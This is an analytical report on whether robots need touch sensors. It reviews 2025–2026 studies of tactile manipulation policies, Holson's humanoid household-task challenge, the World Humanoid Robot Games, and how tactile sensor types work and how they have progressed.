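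Touch sensing produced the largest gains when the wrist camera was off. In the bag task, it raised success from 21.7% to 81.7%, since the remaining cameras showed little of what happened inside the bag. With the wrist camera on, touch raised success from 50.0% to 71.7%.

Adding a close-up wrist camera helped the robot about half as much as adding a pair of touch pads. Compared with the policy that had neither, the camera's gain was 47% of the gain from touch in the bag task, 58% in plug insertion and 50% in wiping. The difference between the two in plug insertion could be due to chance. Even with both, the robot inserted the plug only half of the time.

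In the wiping task, touch helped the robot more with picking up the eraser than with wiping. With the wrist camera on, touch raised the number of successful pickups from 31 to 42 in 60 attempts. Once the robot had the eraser, it finished the job about nine times in ten with or without touch. With the wrist camera off, touch helped with both stages.

The measured benefit of touch in the bag task depends partly on how the team distributed its attempts among the starting positions. Two-thirds of them used the right and far-right positions, where the policy with neither touch nor a wrist camera did worst. If all five positions counted equally, touch would raise success from 34% to 85% without the wrist camera, and from 65% to 78% with it, a gain of 13 points instead of the reported 22. However, some of the positions had only five attempts.

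Yang and colleagues used one robot, one type of touch sensor, one learning method and one training seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A policy trained from another seed would have slightly different habits and a different success rate. Sixty rollouts measure a single policy fairly well, but they can't separate the effect of touch on the gap between two policies from the effect of luck in training. Such luck might explain why the robot seemed to do slightly worse at the bag and whiteboard tasks when it used the wrist camera as well as touch.

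### How software changes the value of a sensor

The benefit of a touch sensor also depends on how the network uses the readings. Tao, Li and Wang (2026), in *ForeTac-VLA*, kept the robot, sensors and 280 demonstrations the same and changed only how a vision-language-action model used touch. Each gripper finger had a coarse 7-by-4 grid of pressure points. The tasks were inserting a peg, handling a fragile crisp, unscrewing a cap and wiping a board, with 20 attempts at each.

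| How the model uses touch | Successes in 80 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 47 | 58.75% |
| Readings simply added to the other inputs | 55 | 68.75% |
| Cross-attention | 64 | 80.00% |
| Cross-attention and a forecast of touch | 65 | 81.25% |
| Two-way cross-attention and a forecast of touch | 76 | 95.00% |

Cross-attention lets each part of the image data draw on the touch readings most relevant to it. In the two-way version, the touch readings also draw on the images. The forecast predicts what the sensors will register over the next third of a second.

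Simply adding touch produced eight more successes, and a better way of combining it with vision produced another nine without any new hardware. On the peg task alone, simply adding touch raised successes from 11 to 12 out of 20, while the full design succeeded all 20 times. A company that tried only the simple version might have concluded that touch barely helps with inserting pegs.

The 95% figure calls for some caution because Tao and colleagues invented the full design and may have tuned it more carefully than the versions it beat. But touch also helped when conditions were harder for the cameras. In dim light, the model without touch fell to 40% and the full design to 80%. With distracting objects on the table, the model without touch fell to 27.5% and the full design to 81.25%.

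Adding touch can make a robot perform worse. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared policies in simulation, all trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. A vision-language-action model without touch averaged 46.3% success over six tasks. Two policies with touch averaged 41.8% and 45.2%, while the paper's own design reached 77.5%. At lifting a can, the model without touch succeeded 59% of the time, and a version of the same model with touch succeeded 26% of the time. Touch readings are new to models trained on images and text, and adapting these models to them with so few examples can apparently damage skills they already had.

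Success also depended on how much of each touch reading the network kept. On four of the tasks, the team's policy succeeded 39.0% of the time without touch, 57.5% with a one-piece summary of each touch image, and 74.3% with all 197 pieces.

Predicting touch seems especially useful for hands with many fingers. In *DexTacWAM*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two five-fingered hands with touch sensors on every fingertip. Their model predicts how the camera view and touch readings will change, and uses these predictions to choose the next movement. When they removed the touch prediction but kept the touch readings as an input, the average score on four tasks fell from 74.7 to 26.6.

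### Training with touch and working without it

Touch sensors wear out and need calibration, so several teams have tried to use them only in the laboratory. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TacitTouch, a method in which a "teacher" policy with touch trains a "student" policy without it. For each recorded moment, the teacher computes a movement from the images, the instruction, the joint positions and the touch readings. The student has to produce the same movement from the same inputs without the touch readings. It also has to reproduce the teacher's intermediate calculations, and removing that requirement lowered its success rate in simulation from 77.5% to 65.0%.

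| Tasks | No touch at any stage | Touch in training only | Touch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 61.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Four real tasks | 50.0% | 72.5% | 76.25% |
| Four further simulated tasks | 28.0% | 30.5% | 62.3% |

The student nearly matched its teacher in the first four simulated tasks, which involve lifting and placing bottles and cans and inserting a tube. As in the teleoperation argument, this shows that the images and joint positions contained enough information for a policy to do almost as well as one with touch, though ordinary training had failed to use it.

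The student may have learned which visual details matter, such as a slight tilt of the tube. It may also have copied movements that work regardless of the contact, such as a firmer grip. Either way, developers could build a robot for these tasks without touch sensors, though they would still have needed the sensors to develop it.

Some of the improvement came from copying itself, since a student that copied a teacher without touch reached 66.0%, up from 61.5%. A student trained the same way to copy a teacher with touch reached 74.5%. The rest of the improvement came from another training term, which rewards matching the human demonstrations directly.

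The method did little for the other four tasks. In the task of inserting an object into a hole, touch raised the teacher's success rate from 25% to 85%, but the student's stayed at 25%. In the task of classifying objects by grasping them, the teacher reached 99% and the student 51%, hardly better than the 48% of a policy that never had touch. The images may lack the necessary information, or the student may have failed to learn to use it; the experiment can't show which. Across all eight simulated tasks, the student recovered about a third of the benefit of touch, compared with almost nine-tenths on the first four.

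A student without touch also depends more on its cameras staying in place. When Yang, Wang and colleagues turned the simulated head camera by up to 30 degrees and the wrist camera by up to 15, the teacher still inserted the tube 99% of the time, while the student's success rate fell from 92% to 58%.

In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a system called TacImag to predict touch readings from camera images, using paired recordings of the two. The robot's policy then receives the predictions as if they came from a real sensor. Over six simulated tasks, success averaged 53.6% with vision alone, 57.5% with predicted forces and 58.2% with real ones.

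Imagined touch adds no new information, because the software computes it from the images and joint positions. It seems to help by making faint visual clues easier for the policy to use. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a real robot that sorted golf balls from table-tennis balls. Imagined touch raised successes only from 4 to 5 out of 15 when the camera was in front of the robot, too far away to show the balls' surface clearly. It raised them from 5 to 11 with a wrist camera, which showed more of the surface.

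Practice can replace touch too, up to a point. Zhao, Haldar and colleagues (2025), in *Touch begins where vision ends*, trained a robot on 32 demonstrations per task and then let it practise for 45 minutes. Its only camera for these tasks was on the wrist. These are its successes in ten attempts:

| Task | Camera only | Camera and practice | Camera, touch and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug | 4 | 9 | 9 |
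| Inserting a USB stick | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Swiping a card | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Practice alone improved the robot's performance with the plug as much as practice and touch combined. It didn't help with the card, because the card hides the reader from the wrist camera as the hand approaches. This robot couldn't swipe the card by sight with the view it had, but a second camera at the side might have shown the slot, so the result doesn't establish that swiping a card requires touch.

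### Six sensors compared

Most of these studies used a single type of sensor, so their results may not apply to others. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested six sensors costing between $5 and $965. For each sensor, it compared two policies trained on the same demonstrations, one that used the sensor's readings and one that ignored them. The numbers below are successes without and then with the touch readings. The robot made 20 attempts with the can and 10 at each of the other tasks, and not every sensor was tested on every task.

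| Sensor | Price | Moving a can of unknown weight | Inserting a plug | Turning a container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pressure point | $5 | 10, 10 | | 6, 8 |
| Pressure grid | $35 | 14, 17 | 1, 3 | |
| Liquid metal | $5 | 10, 15 | | |
| Magnetic | $35 | 17, 18 | 3, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Contact microphone | $27 | 13, 18 | 2, 7 | |
| Camera behind a soft membrane | $965 | 19, 16 | | 2, 7 |

The gains from touch depend on both the sensor and the task. Every sensor helped with the plug and the container. With the can, the effect of adding touch ranged from five more successes to three fewer, the latter with the most expensive sensor.

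The can was empty in half of the attempts and full of marbles in the others, and it looked the same each time. Policies without touch tended to close the gripper to an average width, while policies with touch learned one width for each weight. But the robot also moved the can successfully in 19 of 20 attempts when it ignored the readings of the $965 sensor. The sensor's soft, high-friction surface probably held the heavy can without the robot knowing its weight, which suggests that better rubber on the fingers can sometimes replace touch sensing.

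Friction also complicates comparisons between robots. A touch sensor changes the finger's surface as well as what the robot can sense, so comparing fingers with and without a sensor would mix up the two effects. Zorin and colleagues avoided this by leaving the sensor in place and withholding its readings. High friction made the container harder to turn, because the robot tended to lift it off the table or press too hard for it to turn. Touch readings mostly solved this by letting the policy control its force.

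The kind of signal mattered more than its detail. The $965 sensor produces an image of 320 by 240 points and the $5 sensor produces a single number, yet on the container task the robot succeeded 7 times out of 10 with the first and 8 times out of 10 with the second. Ten attempts are too few to rank the sensors, but any advantage from the extra detail can't have been large. The contact microphone measures only vibration, but it still helped the robot insert seven of ten plugs.

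The software used to process touch readings also affected the results. When Zorin and colleagues processed the pressure grid's readings with a network designed for images, success with the can fell from 85% to 45%, well below the policy without touch. The same change made no difference with the plug. Toyota's team used an image network with the same type of sensor and still gained on most tasks. A method that suits one task or robot may therefore not suit another.

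### Tasks that need touch and tasks that only benefit

None of these experiments shows that a task requires touch in principle, because a failure without touch shows only that one policy, with certain cameras, couldn't do it. The tasks most likely to require touch are those in which the cameras can't see the information the robot needs, such as finding a marker deep inside a bag or telling objects apart by feel. With neither touch nor a wrist camera, Toyota's robot never retrieved the marker from the far-right position in 20 attempts. It succeeded 15 times with touch and 4 times with the wrist camera alone.

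A larger group of tasks, including those involving plugs, USB sticks, straws, bottle caps and whiteboards, benefits from touch without requiring it. Robots can do these tasks with cameras alone, and practice or a good teacher can close much of the gap between robots with and without touch. Touch still makes robots more reliable, especially in poor light or after someone has knocked a camera. It adds little or nothing when a robot is placing a rigid object in plain view.

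For some tasks, neither cameras nor touch was enough. In one simulation by Yang, Wang and colleagues, a robot trying to insert an HDMI connector succeeded 3% of the time, both with and without touch.

A robot that only places boxes could therefore work almost as well without touch. A robot meant to do everything a person can will have to reach into pockets, behind furniture and under other objects, where adding cameras doesn't always help.

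### Why small studies may overstate the gain

Many of these comparisons use 10 or 20 attempts. If two policies each succeed half of the time, their scores over ten attempts each will differ by three or more successes in about one comparison out of four. With 60 attempts each, a gap at least as large in percentage terms (30 points) would occur in only about one comparison out of 700. If teams are more likely to publish a test in which touch helped, the published gains will overstate the benefit of touch on average.

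In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the gain from imagined forces varied widely. It was about 4 percentage points in simulation, where each policy made 1,500 attempts, and 44 points on three tasks with a real robot, where each policy made only 15 attempts per task. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but the tasks also differed. When Yang, Wang and colleagues tried TacImag on four real tasks of their own, it added only 5 points, though they were comparing it with their own method and had little incentive to get the most out of it.

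Researchers also choose the tasks and the cameras. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, the robot had to place a cube while its own arm blocked the view. The team allowed only the head camera, so that a close-up view couldn't solve the problem. Their system scored 90, and the two models without touch each scored 10. This is a reasonable way to study touch, but it doesn't show how well the models would have done with another camera.

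The policy without touch may also be weaker than it needs to be. Yang, Shi and colleagues report two success rates for inserting a tube in simulation without touch, 34% in the main comparison and 64% in a later test of the design's components. With touch, the robot succeeded every time, a gain of 66 or 36 percentage points depending on the baseline.

Some of the researchers have an interest in showing that touch helps. Raunaq Bhirangi and Lerrel Pinto, who worked on the card-swiping study, also helped develop the touch sensor it used. Others are promoting a new way of processing touch. Toyota's study is more convincing partly because it reports a task in which touch added nothing.

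Other flaws make touch look less useful than it could be. In Zorin and colleagues' plug test, policies with touch often felt their way along the socket and got the plug partly in. When that failed, they kept pushing and got stuck, even though the sensor had registered the contact, because no demonstration had shown them how to recover.

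## A challenge built from household tasks thought to need touch

Researchers who compare robots with and without touch usually choose the tasks themselves. In September 2025, Holson instead published 15 household tasks for anyone's robot to attempt. He demonstrated them and explained why he expected them to be difficult. He chose them partly to show the limits of robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers. If the tasks required touch or better fingers, robots with neither should have failed.

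### Four limits and 15 tasks

Holson started from what already worked, which was imitation of hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations, each 10 to 30 seconds long. He saw four limits in robots trained this way:

1. They have no force feedback at the wrists, so operators can't feel how hard the robot is pushing or twisting.
2. They have little control of individual fingers, because operators struggle to do more with a robot hand than open and close it.
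3. They have no sense of touch.
4. They work with a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres.

A robot can fold towels despite all four limits because cloth needs little force, a simple pinch holds it, the cameras can see the grip, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. Holson looked for tasks that lack these advantages.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Enter through a push door with a round knob | Enter through a self-closing push door | Enter through a self-closing pull door |
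| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a lock with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

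The newsletter issue *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson's later explanation of his reasoning. He had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass required force feedback, and that handling keys and socks required hands with many fingers. He had also thought that cleaning the gripper would require a robot that could safely get wet.

He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he expected the first bronze medals within a month or two, and the most difficult tasks to take a year to a year and a half. The exception was the dress shirt, which he thought would take three to ten years.

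The rules required an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken, and it had to succeed only once.

### Ten successes and an orange

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, when its robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. On December 22, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing 11 of the tasks. The company counted ten as successes, including three gold-medal tasks: the pull door, the key and the greasy pan. The eleventh was peeling an orange, which the robot could do only with a tool.

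Holson learned on a visit that the company's robots had no force sensing. Their grippers were simple pincers. The company had adapted its π0.6 model to each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. It had not done everything it could to make the robots reliable.

On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of a task. If a success counts as 100%, the failed attempts must have averaged about 42%. That success rate is good enough for a medal, because a robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in five attempts. Even a robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance in 20 attempts. A household would need a much higher success rate. At 52% per task, a robot that had to make a sandwich, clean its gripper and wipe the counter would complete all three about one time in seven.

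Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had no large-scale robot training. This baseline never completed a task and got only 9% of the way through one on average. π0.6 already had basic physical skills, so a few hours of demonstrations were enough to adapt them to making a sandwich, but a few hours was far too little to teach a model those skills from scratch.

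Robot training therefore limited performance on these tasks, and improving it helped enormously without new sensors. But because the baseline never succeeded, we can't tell from the comparison whether it needed ten or a thousand times as many demonstrations. The company didn't test the same robots with touch sensors, so touch might have prevented some of the remaining failures.

The key task was also easier than the one Holson had described. He wanted someone to drop a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table and used its grippers to turn it the right way round. Holson still lists as unclaimed a version in which the robot receives the key in one hand and unlocks the door without using the other. This version tests fingers much better because the robot can't pass the key from one gripper to the other.

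### A sleeve and an orange peel

The gripper ruled out two of the five gold-medal tasks. One was the dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve that the robot had to turn right side out. The company said it should fix this in its next hardware revision. A narrower gripper could get into the sleeve without more fingers or a sense of touch, but the robot would still have to fasten a button, which Holson considers really hard.

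Physical Intelligence judged that peeling the orange was impossible with the robot's bare gripper. The robot could peel it with a metal tool, although using one broke the rules. It had to keep track of which parts it had peeled and balance its forces to avoid damaging the fruit, and it did both without a force sensor. The gripper's main limitation therefore seems to have been the lack of something like a fingernail.

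Other robot hands may already be able to peel an orange without tools. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (April 2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had done so. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives its time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot. Neither report gives a success rate, and Holson's list of unclaimed medals, which may be older, still includes the orange. If the reports are right, the obstacle was one company's gripper rather than robot hands in general, since another robot's hand has peeled an orange at least once.

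A poor gripper can also make a possible task harder to learn. Physical Intelligence found the sock quite difficult because of the gripper's shape, and its robot needed about eight hours of data. According to Machine Heart, Xingdong Era's robot learned the task from 120 examples and Physical Intelligence's from 176. The companies also used different models, so better hands may not explain the difference.

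### How robots managed without force sensors

Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators". He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force measurements, but more demonstrations were enough.

He thinks the robots succeeded because of their wrist cameras. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics, whose robot rolled the matched socks, both rely on these cameras to judge force from how things bend. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the cameras show how much the knife and the bread bend.

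A robot can also control force without measuring it. Its joint controllers push harder the further a joint is from its target, so the arm behaves somewhat like a spring. Suppose the knife presses with 5 newtons for every centimetre between its target and actual positions (an invented figure). If the policy sets the target 1 centimetre below the surface of the bread, the knife presses with about 5 newtons. Demonstrations that record the operator's commands contain this offset, so a policy can learn it. The method works less well when the policy's estimate of the surface's position is wrong. If the bread is 2 millimetres higher than estimated, the force rises by 1 newton, which hardly matters for a sandwich but might for something more fragile.

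The tasks also suited cameras better than Holson had intended. The robot can't see part of its work inside a sock or a sleeve, but most of the other work is in plain view. None of the 15 tasks requires it to find an object by feel, the way Toyota's robot had to find the marker in the bag. Scientific American asked Holson how a robot could find keys in a pocket without touch, and he said nobody knows yet. The results are strong evidence that robots can do some forceful and delicate work without touch sensors, but weak evidence about work they can't see.

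Holson now expects home robots much sooner than he did, but he doubts that the company's robots would do as well elsewhere. He warns that the same policy might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, so a skill that took nine hours to record in one room would take 90 hours after one step and 900 after two. Touch might reduce the amount of data needed, since a pressure pad registers contact the same way under any lighting, but these entries couldn't test that.

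### Eggs, hammers and duvets

With most of the medals gone within about three months, Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, set 15 harder tasks.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind up and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put a cover on a duvet |
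| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding | Sort a poker hand |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

In the first round, a robot could pause to plan at almost any point, but it has no time to pause while catching an egg. Someone has to throw the egg from at least 3 feet (0.9 metres) away, and at 3 metres a second it covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. A robot that carries out 0.4 seconds of movement before it plans again could still be following its old plan when the egg arrives, although a high, slow throw would give it more time.

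Other tasks require more strength or finer finger control. Hammering the nail takes a very firm grip and a fast swing, and the nail's head must end up flush with the wood. To sort the poker hand, the robot has to pick up five cards and rearrange them while hiding them from an opponent. The duvet task requires reach and takes time. A robot gets 46 minutes for it, ten times as long as Holson needed, and several robots may work together.

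Holson added the ketchup because some readers thought the robots in the first round had waved a sponge without cleaning much. This time, the robot must leave no residue on the counter. The complaint also weakens the evidence from the first round, because a robot can imitate the motion of wiping without pressing hard enough to clean. Checking for residue is a better test of whether the robot controls its force.

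No second-round winner had attracted wide attention by early December 2026. The tasks may be much harder, or fewer companies may have entered.

### Fast runners and clumsy hands

Holson created his challenge partly out of disappointment with the first World Humanoid Robot Games, where kickboxing drew more attention than chores. The second Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, attracted 2,056 robots and included contests set in places such as factories, hotels and homes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026).

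A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (AP, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again*, 2026). It also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt*, 2026). At least in short races on a flat track, motors no longer keep robots slower than people.

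Stopping was harder. Several sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers. Some robots hit the barrier even when their operators had sent the stop command in time, according to the newspaper report *人形机器人何时摆脱“遥操”* (*China Electronics News*, 2026). Shaoshan Liu, the advocate of dexterous hands, told the newspaper that the robots are fast because they have powerful joints, light bodies and good balance, but that their starts and stops show weak judgement.

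A new contest for dexterous hands came closer to Holson's tasks. Its eight events were assembling power tools, weighing powder, building with blocks, fixing nails, opening bottles, unpacking boxes, picking up beans with tweezers and connecting cables. Robots could work on their own or under remote control, but remote-controlled runs earned half the points, according to *Beijing Daily* in *八大难题考验机器人指尖功夫* (2026).

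Even with that penalty, a remotely controlled hand won the nail event. MANUS's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that the operator wore the company's gloves, which track finger movements. If remote and autonomous robots competed for the same medals, no autonomous robot earned more than half of the available points, because that score would have won. By the teleoperation argument, the autonomous robots probably lacked skill more than hardware, unless their hands were much worse than the winner's.

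Two other events, connecting cables and packing boxes, fit the same explanation. Almost all the teams that fully completed either task used remote control, *China Electronics News* reported. One autonomous robot knocked its packing box askew and didn't adjust, so it put every later medicine carton in the wrong place. A team from the robotic hand maker Linkerbot had trained its robot on cables for about a month, but the cable at the Games was softer, which made it harder to grasp and line up with the socket.

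The cable illustrates Holson's worry about new tables and socks. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, sees the same problem across the industry. He says robots can succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed setting after enough training, but their performance falls sharply after small changes. A touch sensor could have registered that the cable was softer, but the robot would also have had to learn how to respond.

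Autonomous robots did much better at weighing powder, and the chief judge said that many of them had achieved excellent scores. A robot can read the scale after each scoop and adjust the next one, so it doesn't need to feel the weight of the powder. This makes touch less necessary than it seems for a task in which tilting the spoon slightly too far spills the powder.

Moving the beans with tweezers was difficult even with a person controlling the robot. An operator in a sensor suit guided Prime U, a wheeled robot with 60 degrees of freedom, and got three soybeans into the container. The event lasts five minutes, and a person holding the tweezers directly could move far more beans in that time. Better learning alone might not close this gap, because the robot's hands, the remote-control equipment or the operator's lack of touch feedback could each have caused it.

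Robots also struggled with long jobs. In a firefighting event, they had to identify two mock hazardous substances, close three valves and use a fire extinguisher within 30 minutes. Only three of the 12 competing teams finished, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills*. Even fairly capable robots could get this result, because a robot that succeeds at each of six steps 80% of the time will complete all six only about 26% of the time.

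## How quickly touch sensors have improved

Most of the robots in Holson's challenge worked without touch, although engineers were already using optical fibres to observe how silicone deformed in the 1980s, according to *GelSight* (Yuan, Dong and Adelson, 2017). Touch sensors have since become much smaller and cheaper. They work in several ways, but none detects everything a fingertip feels.

### A camera behind soft gel

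The most detailed touch sensors contain a camera that watches the back of a soft, transparent pad. The best known is GelSight, which dates from 2009. It measures shape in four steps:

1. An object presses into the gel, and a thin reflective coating on the gel takes on the object's shape.
2. Red, green and blue lights shine on the coating from different directions, so the colour of each spot depends on which way it slopes.
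3. Software converts each colour into a slope, using a table that engineers make beforehand by pressing a small ball of known size into the gel.
4. The software combines the slopes into a height map of the surface.

The height map doesn't directly show force, so the makers estimate it by printing black dots under the coating and tracking how they move. The dots spread outwards when an object presses straight down, shift together when it pulls sideways, and rotate when it twists. Shortly before an object slips, the dots at the edge of the contact start to move less than those in the middle, which can give a robot time to tighten its grip. A ball and a flat plate can move the dots in the same way while pressing with different forces, so Yuan, Dong and Adelson trained a neural network to estimate force from the images.

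Their fingertip version shows details of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres and usually detects forces below 0.05 newtons, the weight of about 5 grams. But the camera needs some distance to focus, so the sensor is thick and hard to fit around a curved palm. The camera also takes only 30 images a second, so it misses most vibrations.

### Grids of resistors

A pressure grid is much thinner. *FlexiTac* (Huang and Li, 2026) describes a pad less than a millimetre thick. Its middle layer is a film whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Copper strips run lengthwise on one side of the film and crosswise on the other, and each crossing is a sensing point. A circuit board scans the whole grid, one crossing at a time, 100 times a second. The fingertip pad has 12 strips in one direction and 32 in the other, so 44 strips form 384 sensing points.

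The pad mainly measures pressure straight into its surface and misses the sideways pull of an object that is starting to slide. But pressure alone is easier to simulate than the images from a gel sensor, so a robot can practise with a simulated pad before it uses a real one.

In a grid, current can also leak through neighbouring crossings and produce false readings. *HiPi* (2026) combines an easily reproduced pad with electronics that reduce this leakage. *OpenTac* (2026) adds a soft, structured layer that spreads a sideways pull over several sensing points, so software can estimate the pull from the pattern of their readings. Its electronics can take about a thousand readings a second when only a small part of the pad is being touched.

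### Magnets in soft skin

A third kind detects how magnets move. The sensor in *eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a springy 3D-printed lattice containing four small magnets, which someone inserts while the printer is paused. Pressing on the lattice moves the magnets, and five chips underneath each measure the change in the magnetic field in three directions. One neural network converts these 15 numbers into the position and depth of the contact, and others estimate force.

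The sensor located a contact to within about 0.5 millimetres. Its typical error was 0.27 newtons for pressing force and 0.12 newtons for sideways force. The location test used a single rounded probe, so it doesn't show whether the sensor could separate two contacts or recognise a complicated shape. The sensor's fifteen numbers also contain far less detail than a camera image.

Magnetic sensors can also respond to phones, tools and one another. In an earlier eFlesh design, a neighbouring sensor could produce as strong a signal as pressing the pad halfway down. Pattabiraman and colleagues reduced this interference to the equivalent of less than 0.2 newtons by alternating the direction of the magnets, so that their fields largely cancel outside the sensor. They warn that stronger fields near industrial power equipment might still interfere.

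### Force sensors in the finger or wrist

A typical force sensor has a stiff metal part instead of a soft skin. The metal bends very slightly under load, and small gauges convert the bending into electrical signals. Many of these sensors measure force in three directions and twist around three axes, which is useful for tasks such as pushing a plug into a socket, but they don't measure where the contact is.

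A wrist sensor is also poor at measuring grip. Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VTAM* that the forces from two opposing fingers cancel at the wrist. If each finger squeezes an egg with 5 newtons, the wrist sensor registers the egg's weight but not the squeeze. A sensor in each finger measures the squeeze, but adds cost and bulk.

### Progress since 2009

The first GelSight was a box 30 centimetres on each side. By 2017 it measured 35 by 35 by 60 millimetres, small enough for a gripper but still too big for most robot hands. *DIGIT* (Lambeta, Chou and colleagues, 2020) cut the volume to less than a seventh of the 2017 version's, doubled the number of images a second and roughly halved the cost of parts.

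| Sensor | Detail | Readings a second | Sensing area | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GelSight fingertip (2017) | 0.02–0.03 mm | 30 | 18 × 14 mm | About $30 |
| DIGIT (2020) | Finer than 1 mm | 60 | 19 × 16 mm | $15 each for 1,000 |
| eFlesh (2025) | Locates one contact to 0.5 mm | 100 | 40 × 40 mm block | Under $5 for magnets, plus circuit board |
| FlexiTac (2026) | Points 2 mm apart | 100 | About 24 × 64 mm | About $30 |

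The "detail" column mixes different measurements, so readers can't use it to rank the sensors. Progress is clearer within one type of sensor. Fingertip pressure grids on robots such as the PR2 had a resolution of 5 millimetres. *A Low-Cost, Easy-to-Manufacture, Flexible, Multi-Taxel Tactile Sensor* (2021) describes 14-point sensors with a resolution of 4.5 millimetres that cost less than $5 each. FlexiTac's 2-millimetre spacing fits about five times as many points into the same area as the 2021 sensor.

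The parts for touch sensors can't get much cheaper. About $25 of FlexiTac's $30 cost is for a general-purpose microcontroller, and the two printed circuits in a pad cost $1.36 when a laboratory orders 1,000 sets. But a finished sensor can cost far more than its parts, and the camera-based sensor that Zorin and colleagues tested cost $965.

Gels have become tougher. Lambeta and colleagues rubbed three of them with an abrasive tip and measured how much more light came through the damaged coating. After 15 passes, the increase was 0.3% for DIGIT and more than 800% for an older GelSight gel and a commercial one. This comparison overstates DIGIT's advantage because its coating let through much more light to begin with, but the other two gels were unusable after five passes.

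Evidence that touch sensors last a long time is harder to find. *ReSkin* (2021), which describes a magnetic skin costing less than $30, reports accurate measurements beyond 50,000 contacts. A factory robot making about 11,500 grasps a day would reach that number in under five days. The skin may well last longer, but a factory would need evidence of months of use.

### Compared with a fingertip

Robot touch sensors can have far fewer or far more sensing points than skin over the same area. FlexiTac has 25 points per square centimetre, about a tenth of the density of nerve fibres in a fingertip. DIGIT's camera has about 100,000 pixels per square centimetre, about 400 times the density of the fibres.

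But most pixels record nearly the same thing as their neighbours, while nerve fibres of different types respond to pressure, stretch and vibration. The skin's Pacinian corpuscles respond best to 200 to 300 vibrations a second, but DIGIT can follow only up to 30, and the magnetic sensors and FlexiTac up to 50. A sensor would need at least 400 to 600 readings a second to cover the corpuscles' best range. OpenTac's electronics are fast enough for that, at least when the contact is small.

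Engineers can already build touch sensors that outperform skin on several measures at once. One research fingertip, with about 8.3 million sensing points, detects features as small as 7 thousandths of a millimetre, vibrations of up to 10,000 cycles a second, and heat. A lack of fine detail is therefore unlikely to be holding touch sensing back. Skin still has the advantages of covering the whole hand and repairing itself.

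### Why cameras got ahead

In *AnySkin*, Bhirangi, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024) say cameras became standard on robots because a suitable one costs less than $20 and fits many robots, and a model trained with one camera usually works with another. Phones also created a huge market for small cameras, but no consumer product has done the same for touch sensors. In *Teaching robots to perceive, understand, and interact through touch*, Meta AI compares touch researchers to vision researchers who have to build their own cameras or buy expensive professional ones. Meta arranged for the company GelSight to manufacture its DIGIT touch sensor to make it easier to obtain.

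Unlike a camera, a touch sensor also has to make contact with objects. It needs a soft surface for a stable grip, and soft surfaces wear out. Moving fingers bend the sensor's wires, and a grid of sensors can need many wires.

Readings drift as the soft material changes with use. Pattabiraman and colleagues pressed their sensor at the same points in five rounds, trained a network on the first four and tested it on the fifth. Its location error was 0.5 millimetres, compared with 0.4 when they mixed readings from all five rounds before choosing the test data. The increase is small, but it appeared within one experiment. Drift can also resemble a light touch in the readings a policy receives. *TacVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by withholding the pad's readings from the policy until enough of its 120 points register pressure.

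Replacing a worn pad can cause a bigger change. Bhirangi and colleagues trained policies to insert a plug, then fitted a new pad without retraining the policies. They also timed ten non-experts changing the pads. Each success rate below comes from 30 attempts. Policies that used only cameras succeeded 17% of the time.

| Sensor | Time to replace pad | Success with original pad | Success with new pad |
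|---|---|---|---|
| AnySkin | 12 seconds | 67% | 53% |
| ReSkin | 82 seconds if glued, 236 if screwed on | 60% | 17% |
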